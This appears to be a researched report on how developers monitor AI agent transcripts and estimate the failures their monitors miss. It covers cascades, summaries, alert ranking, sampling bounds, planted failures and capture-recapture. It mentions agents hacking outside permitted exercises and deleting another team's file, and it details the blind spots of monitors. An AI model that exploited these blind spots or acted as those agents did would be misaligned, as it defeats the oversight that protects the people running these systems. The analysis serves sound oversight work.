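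A cascade can catch only the failures that its first, low-compute monitor passes on to the more accurate one, so the first monitor's threshold for flagging should be low. The extra false alarms use compute but don't reach reviewers, as long as the accurate monitor removes them.

### When both monitors make the same mistakes

The figure of 200 false alerts assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. If both monitors wrongly flag the same authorised deployment scripts as attacks, the transcripts passed to the accurate monitor will include more of the ones it gets wrong, and there will be more than 200 false alerts.

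If the accurate monitor ran on all 10 million transcripts, it would raise 10,000 false alarms. The cascade raises only those false alarms that the cheap monitor also flags.

| Share of the accurate monitor's false alarms that the cheap monitor also flags | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 200 | 4.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.09% |

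In the bottom row, the cascade still saves computing but doesn't reduce the number of false alerts reviewers get. Shared misses do less harm, since the cascade catches 9.0 failures instead of 8.6 if the accurate monitor would also miss every failure that the low-compute monitor misses.

The bottom row, where the accurate monitor wrongly flags 5% of the harmless transcripts it receives, is plausible. The second stage of Anthropic's check on Claude Code lets through about the same share of the first stage's false alarms. A developer can avoid underestimating false alarms by measuring the accurate monitor's false positive rate on transcripts that the cheap one has flagged, rather than on ordinary traffic.

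Combining monitors that work differently also helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of an activation probe and a separate language model were less correlated than those of two language models. At the same refusal rate on harmless conversations, the probe and the larger language model together blocked more attacks than the two language models did, and used less compute.

### A cascade on real traffic

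Anthropic's final system in that paper uses a probe to check every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. It then uses a weighted combination of the two models' scores to decide whether to refuse. In a trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the system would have wrongly refused at most about 1 in 2,000 queries.

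The system cost about a fortieth as much to run as a single classifier that read everything, but it didn't refuse less often. The single classifier refused 0.038% of queries, and an earlier cascade without a probe refused 0.036%.

A cascade's total compute is the compute for the first monitor plus the share of traffic it passes on multiplied by the compute for the accurate one. In the earlier cascade, a model a third of the size read everything and passed on about 10%, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as the accurate monitor alone. A probe uses almost no compute, so a cascade that starts with one and passes on 5.5% of traffic uses about 0.055 times as much. This is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's compute, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

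Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which a probe dismisses inputs with low scores, flags those with high scores and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a slightly lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

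Both teams were looking for harmful requests or conversations, which people write on purpose and which often contain several suspicious sentences. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* was trained using scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't cause a whole conversation to be flagged. A 30-token command would still stand out after this averaging, but a single wrong character in a payment address might not.

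### Summaries

A summary can save reviewers far more reading than a segment, because it covers the whole transcript. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic monitored customers who let Claude operate a computer. The system condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. It then summarises hundreds of those summaries, usually from one user, into a report that assigns a level of harm and cites examples. Reviewers read the report first and open the examples only if it looks worrying.

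This works well for harm that is visible only in aggregate. One request to click a button could be a website test, but thousands may be advertising fraud. The summaries also picked up harms that nobody had listed in advance, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Local failures are harder to catch with summaries. A 300-token summary of a 300,000-token transcript is a thousandth of its length, so a 30-token command appears in it only if the summarising model identifies it as important. "The agent freed disk space by removing old files" is a reasonable summary of the session in which the agent deleted another team's cache file, but it would give a reviewer no reason to look further.

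Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine harm. These scores come from a mixture of real use and deliberate tests. If failures occur in 1 in 10,000 interactions, the summaries could omit every failure and 98% of them could still be complete enough. To check whether summaries include rare failures, a developer would have to test them on transcripts with known local failures.

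Tian and colleagues tried the same method on agents carrying out harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall. Monitors typically detected 65% to 85% of these tasks, and summaries improved detection by up to 13%. They measured detection only on harmful tasks, so some of the gain could have come from monitors flagging everything more readily. Most runs also ended within ten steps, and the whole task was harmful, so the test provides little evidence about detecting one bad command in a long session.

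Passing on quotations instead of a summary has a similar weakness. In the tests on three sets of agent tasks, one version had a first model pick out suspicious excerpts and a second model judge them. On coding problems, this caught 17 percentage points more sabotage than the next best method, at a false positive rate of 1%. On longer office tasks, it did worse with one of the monitors because the first model often classified the harmful part as innocent and didn't quote it. Yang and colleagues' ledgers could also lose the signal when their neutral wording made a bad pattern look ordinary.

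### Ranking alerts to fit a review budget

Reviewers with a fixed number of hours can sort transcripts by score and read from the top until they reach their *review budget*, the number of alerts they can handle. The next table applies this method to the 10 million transcripts with 10 failures, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that the means for transcripts with and without failures are 4 standard deviations apart.

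| Transcripts read | Failures found | Transcripts read per additional failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 8 |
| 200 | 4.6 | 93 |
| 2,000 | 6.8 | 810 |
| 20,000 | 8.7 | 9,400 |

The top of the list is worth reading even though failures are one in a million. After that, reviewers find only about two more failures each time they read ten times as much.

A company can decide when to stop reading alerts by comparing the cost of reading one with the cost of missing a failure. Suppose reading an alert costs $10 in reviewer time and a missed failure costs $10,000 on average. An alert is then worth reading if it has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. In this example, reviewers should stop after about 1,000 transcripts, when they have found about six of the ten failures. If a missed failure cost $1 million, they should read far more.

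*ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents that carry out authorised hacking, makes a similar distinction. A miss lets the agent attack something outside its permitted targets, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a human reviewer, though many false alarms may tire the reviewer. The paper therefore recommends two settings, one that keeps recall high at low cost and one that raises recall as far as possible before precision drops sharply.

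Some failures do more harm than others, so it makes sense to rank alerts by probability multiplied by likely damage. But poor damage estimates can push whole categories of failure off the list, as happened with the deleted computing jobs at Anthropic. Grouping near-identical alerts also helps, because otherwise one misunderstood script could fill all the top places. Because reviewers never see the bottom of the list, a company needs random audits to find out what the ranking misses.

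### Waiting for a second signal

Reviewers can also ignore a first signal and act only if more follow. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies this approach for detecting hackers on computer networks and derives how long to wait after an alarm before acting. In simulations, a simplified version of this rule did better than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

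Waiting for several alarms works because, by the odds form of Bayes' rule, each independent alarm multiplies the odds that a user is a hacker. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it multiplies them by 90. If 1 user in 10,000 is a hacker, the probability is 0.9% after one alarm, 45% after two and nearly 99% after three. This assumes that hackers keep behaving suspiciously and that normal users set off alarms at random, but a normal user with an unusual job may set off the same alarm every day.

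Requiring two flagged segments before flagging a transcript can miss most failures that happen only once. If a monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate per segment, the rule cuts the share of harmless 100-segment transcripts flagged from 9.5% to 0.5%. But it catches only about 8.5% of transcripts of that length with a single failed segment, because at least one of the two flags has to be a false alarm. Waiting for a second flag also gives the agent time to do more damage, and a deleted file may already be impossible to recover.

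The rule is more useful for failures that recur across sessions, such as an agent that keeps ignoring the same restriction. For these failures, reviewers could count signals per agent or user instead of per transcript.

### Evidence from breast screening

Most evidence for these designs comes from tests with artificial failures or from calculations. A large randomised trial tested machine ranking in breast screening, where targets are also rare. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which included about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

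The workload figures come from an earlier paper on the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of call-backs with cancer | 30% | 26% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
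| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no measurable increase in false alarms. The trial can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the marks on the images, which may have helped radiologists notice more cancers.

The gain in recall is also uncertain. Gommers and colleagues counted a cancer as missed if it was found between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Those rates imply about 82 and 93 missed cancers, a difference of only about 11, even though screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Some of the additional cancers might not have caused symptoms for years.

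The comparison with transcripts fails in one important respect. At least one radiologist read every examination, including those the AI rated low risk, but nobody can read every transcript even once. A company that uses ranking to choose what people read will therefore miss every failure that its monitor scores too low.

Cancers were also far more common, at about 6 per 1,000 women. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts contained a failure, about 0.5% of alerts from a monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity would be real, compared with 30% of call-backs in the trial. The researchers could count missed cancers because most eventually cause symptoms, whereas a failure in an unread transcript may never be noticed.

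## How can anyone estimate the failures a monitor missed?

Reviewers can measure a monitor's precision by opening a few hundred alerts and counting the real failures. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on failures in transcripts the monitor didn't flag, which reviewers had no reason to open. In the worked example, the monitor caught 90 failures among its 10,089 alerts and missed 10 among the other 989,911 transcripts.

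Lawyers have had this problem for decades, because each side in a lawsuit has to find the relevant documents in a collection that may be too large to read, and sees only what its search returns. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested a search system on about 40,000 documents from a corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers kept asking for new searches until they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had about 20%. Precision was 79%, so nothing in the documents they saw suggested that they had missed so many.

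Many of the missed documents used unexpected words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but people who might have been to blame tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A monitor could likewise raise accurate alerts about the failures its developers had in mind but miss those that look different.

The experiment took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, which Blair and Maron considered too few for random sampling of the whole collection to be practical. Serious failures by AI agents may be thousands of times rarer.

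### What a sample with no failures proves

Suppose reviewers read N randomly chosen units, either transcripts or segments, and find no failures. If a share p of all units contain a failure, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/N, known as the *rule of three*. For example, finding no failures in 300 random transcripts shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all transcripts contain one.

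To show that fewer than 1 in a million unflagged transcripts contain a failure, reviewers would have to read 3 million of them and find nothing. Even that may not establish good recall. If failures occur in 1 in a million transcripts and the monitor misses a tenth of them, the missed ones occur in about 1 in 10 million. Reviewers would have to read 30 million transcripts to confirm a rate that low.

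Reading time grows in proportion to transcript length. At the reading speed used earlier, 3 million transcripts of 5,000 tokens would take about 390 years of full-time work, and 3 million of 500,000 tokens would take about 39,000 years. Reading random segments instead of whole transcripts doesn't reduce the work if each failure is confined to one segment. With 200 segments per transcript, the failure rate per segment is 200 times lower than the rate per transcript, so reviewers need 200 times as many segments and read the same amount of text.

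The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 70%, the bound rises from 3/N to about 4.3/N. People who audit unflagged transcripts expect to find nothing, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that this expectation will make them miss more failures.

### Checking the discarded documents

In an *elusion test*, lawyers check a random sample of the documents they have set aside as irrelevant to estimate elusion, the share that are actually relevant. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required this test in a dispute over drug prices, in its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). The court set a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which takes a sample of about 2,400 documents, whatever the size of the collection. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted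 Review* (2021) describes a resulting "odd fixation on the number 2399" among lawyers.

The court reasoned that sampling would turn the unknown number of missed documents into a known one. When failures are rare, however, sampling leaves a very wide range of possible values. If reviewers read 2,400 of the unflagged transcripts in the worked example, they would have about a 98% chance of finding none of the 10 missed failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate among unflagged transcripts could then be as high as 0.125%, or about 1,240 missed failures. Since the monitor caught 90, its recall could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

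In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) criticise vendors and commentators for implying that the margin of error in such a sample applies to recall. They argue that a sample of this size can identify a major failure of a search but can't guarantee that the search succeeded.

A low elusion rate doesn't mean high recall either, because elusion is a share of the discarded documents and the miss rate is a share of the relevant ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives the example of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of which are relevant. Reviewers check 1,500 of the 491,500 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. That implies about 3,300 missed documents and a recall of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. The interval would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the total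 of 10,000, which is also estimated from a sample.

Elusion tests can mislead even when relevant documents are common. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) studied a large Irish lawsuit in which barristers read the documents that software ranked highest. The researchers compared elusion tests with a blind check of samples from every group of documents, including those the barristers had read and marked irrelevant. In five of six comparisons, the elusion test gave a recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind check, and in the sixth it was 14 points lower. The result also depends heavily on who reads the sample. For one request, the original reviewer's reading of the elusion sample implied a recall of 91%, while an independent reviewer's implied 40%. Two of the researchers had developed a rival to the software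 they criticised, but that doesn't explain why two readings of the same sample differed so much.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post for specialists in legal document review, cites a more extreme case from a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion test found no relevant documents among those the software had set aside, which implied 100% recall. When an expert checked a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, recall was 64%. The 24 reviewers had read many of the missed documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant. The elusion test didn't cover documents that anyone had read.

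An audit of an AI monitor would have the same gap if it covered only unflagged transcripts. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on flawed training environments, and those environments would not appear in a sample of ones the monitor had not flagged. Auditors therefore need to sample dismissed flags as well.

### What the companies' results imply

OpenAI's monitor raised no top-severity alerts in tens of millions of transcripts. If we take 10 million as a cautious minimum, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of such alerts in similar traffic. The rate of failures could be higher, because it equals the rate of correct alerts divided by recall, the share of failures the monitor catches. The upper bound on the rate of top-severity failures would be 6 in 10 million if recall were 50%, and 30 in 10 million if it were 10%. The result gives no bound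 for kinds of failure that the monitor can't detect at all.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again. If the search has recall r and its errors are independent, the probability of finding four out of four is r^4. This equals 5% when r is about 47%, so the result supports a recall of at least 47% with 95% confidence. Counting the seven runs in these incidents separately would raise the lower bound to 65%, but four of them attacked the same company and are hardly independent tests.

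Even 47% is generous, because all four incidents came from one partner's exercises and Anthropic designed the wider search after learning about them. The figure doesn't apply to other kinds of failure, such as an agent damaging an internal system without going online.

OpenAI's monitor similarly flagged every case that employees had reported separately, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. By the same calculation, 10 independent reports would support a recall of at least 74%, and 100 would support at least 97%. But employees report what they notice, and a failure that was obvious to the person using the agent was probably also easy for the monitor to detect.

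### Planting known failures

A company can avoid the shortage of real failures by planting transcripts with known failures in ordinary traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. If the monitor catches all 300 planted failures, the rule of three gives a miss rate of at most about 1%. If it misses 15, the estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. This takes hundreds of transcripts instead of millions, because every planted transcript contains a failure.

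Recall measured on planted failures applies only to failures like them. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of obvious failures in short transcripts and 40% of subtle ones in the middle of long transcripts. If 90% of the planted failures are the first kind and 10% are the second, measured recall is 92%. If real failures are evenly split between the two, actual recall is 69%. A developer also can't apply a standard correction for length, because the effect of length depends on the failure.

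To see where a monitor fails, a developer could test three transcript lengths, three positions for the failure and two levels of subtlety, which makes 18 combinations. Showing that the miss rate is at most 5% in each would take at least 59 planted failures per combination, or 1,062 in all, even if the monitor missed none. The planted failures also have to differ from one another, because copying one malicious command into 300 transcripts tests the monitor on many surroundings but only one command. With 10 commands copied 30 times each, if the monitor treats every copy of a command alike, catching them all supports only the claim that recall is at least 74% for commands in general.

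A company can easily measure and match the length of real transcripts, but matching the subtlety of real failures is much harder. It can model planted failures on ones it has already confirmed, but most of those are known because a monitor or a person noticed them, so they are probably easier to detect than average. Ahmadia and colleagues also warn against validating a system on examples used to train or tune it. A developer who adjusts the monitor's prompt until it catches every planted failure needs a new set to measure recall.

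People also can't plant a failure they haven't thought of. Anthropic admits that before the hacking incidents it had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. Planted failures written by the same people would probably have left out that situation too. The company says it is an open research problem to build tests that represent a system's real behaviour.

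A company can also use planted failures to test its reviewers and auditors. It can put some in the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers dismiss. Mixing others into a random audit lets it estimate the auditors' recall and correct the bound from the rule of three.

### Comparing two monitors

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and then catching a second group. The share of the second group that has tags should roughly equal the share of the whole population caught the first time. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains this method, called *capture-recapture*, and notes that researchers also use it to count faults in software.

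Suppose two monitors read the same transcripts. After reviewers have removed the false alarms, monitor A has found 40 failures and monitor B has found 30, with 20 in common. B found 20 of A's 40, so its recall appears to be 50%. If B's 30 failures are half of the total, there are 60 in all:

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the monitors found 50 different failures (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves about 10 that neither found. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a total of 59.5. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 50 to 70, so the number that neither found could be from 0 to 20.

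Removing false alarms matters because the two monitors rarely raise the same ones. If 30 false alarms remained on B's list, the estimated total would double to 120. Reviewers also have to check that both monitors flagged the same action, because two alerts in one long transcript may concern different actions.

The estimate assumes that the monitors' misses are independent. Suppose there are really 100 failures, and 40 of them are subtle actions deep in long transcripts that neither monitor can recognise. One monitor still finds 40 failures and the other 30, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. They have missed 50 failures instead of 10, and their combined recall is 50% instead of 83%, but nobody could tell this from the three counts. Two language models with similar training are likely to miss the same kinds of failure. If the monitors instead specialise in different failures,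 they find fewer in common and the estimate is too high.

Software engineers have used the method since Eick and colleagues applied it in 13 inspections to the defects that different inspectors found in the same design. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that the true number of defects was unknown, so the researchers couldn't check their estimates.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) estimated how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log, and checked the estimates against a complete count kept by the test system. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs for technical problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 90%.

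This worked because the estimate compared two kinds of evidence, the logs of what the agent did and a record of the system's final state. When the estimate used only the activity logs, its interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before.

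These were missing log entries rather than missed failures, but the same reasoning suggests pairing a monitor with something other than a second language model. Two models might both mistake the deletion of the shared cache file for routine cleanup, while the storage system's records would show that another team's file had disappeared. User complaints are another independent source, but only for failures that someone notices.

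### Auditing suspicious transcripts more often

Auditors find more missed failures if they concentrate on transcripts that scored just below the threshold. Under the normal distributions used earlier, 7 or 8 of the 10 missed failures in the worked example would be among the 40,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. Auditors who read 2,000 of those at random would find 0.4 failures on average, compared with 0.02 if they drew the 2,000 from the whole unflagged set. That is about 19 times as many, though they would still probably find none.

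To estimate the total number missed, auditors have to weight each failure they find by how unlikely they were to read it. If they read 1 in 20 of the high-scoring transcripts, each failure found there represents 20. If they also read 1,000 of the 950,000 low-scoring transcripts, a single failure there represents 950 and would dominate the estimate. If they found none, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be 2,850 failures. Weighted sampling is a good way to find examples of what the monitor misses, but it doesn't show that low-scoring transcripts are safe.

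Blair and Maron accepted a similar limit. They sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents, so they did not count any that were elsewhere. Their figure of 20% is therefore a maximum for the lawyers' recall.

Auditors can also focus on transcripts where a failure would do the most harm, such as those of agents that can change shared systems. This can give a firmer bound than sampling by score. If only 5% of agents have permission to delete shared files, auditors looking for such deletions can skip the transcripts of the other 95%. But the record of permissions has to be right. Anthropic missed an incident in its first scan because its list of runs with internet access was incomplete.

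### What a monitoring report would have to state

A count of alerts or confirmed incidents doesn't allow readers to judge recall. They would also need the following information.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Transcripts produced, the share monitored, and what was left out | The monitor misses every failure in text it never reads |
| The definition of a failure, and whether counts are per action, segment or transcript | Both can change a rate by orders of magnitude |
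| Alerts raised, read, confirmed and dismissed | Failures can be lost after the monitor has flagged them |
| Planted failures caught and missed, by type, length and position | An overall average can hide a weakness in long transcripts |
| Size of the random audits, how auditors chose the transcripts, and what they found | This gives an upper bound on the failures missed |
| Time between each failure and its discovery | A monitor may find a failure too late to prevent harm |

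Each estimate of recall also needs a confidence interval, because chance alone can make an estimate from a sample too high or too low (Webber, 2012, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*). If a monitor catches all 4 failures in one sample and all 300 in another, its estimated recall is 100% in both, but the samples support minimum recalls of 47% and 99%.

American courts have already required something similar from companies in lawsuits. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken* describes an order in a case about chicken prices. An expert had to judge a mixed sample of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read, without knowing which were which. The company then had to give the other side the recall estimate, the decision on each document and every relevant document it had missed. An AI company could do the same with confirmed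 alerts, dismissed alerts and unflagged transcripts, though it would need much larger samples for rare failures and would have to remove users' private data. Publishing the missed failures would let outsiders see whether they resemble the planted ones.
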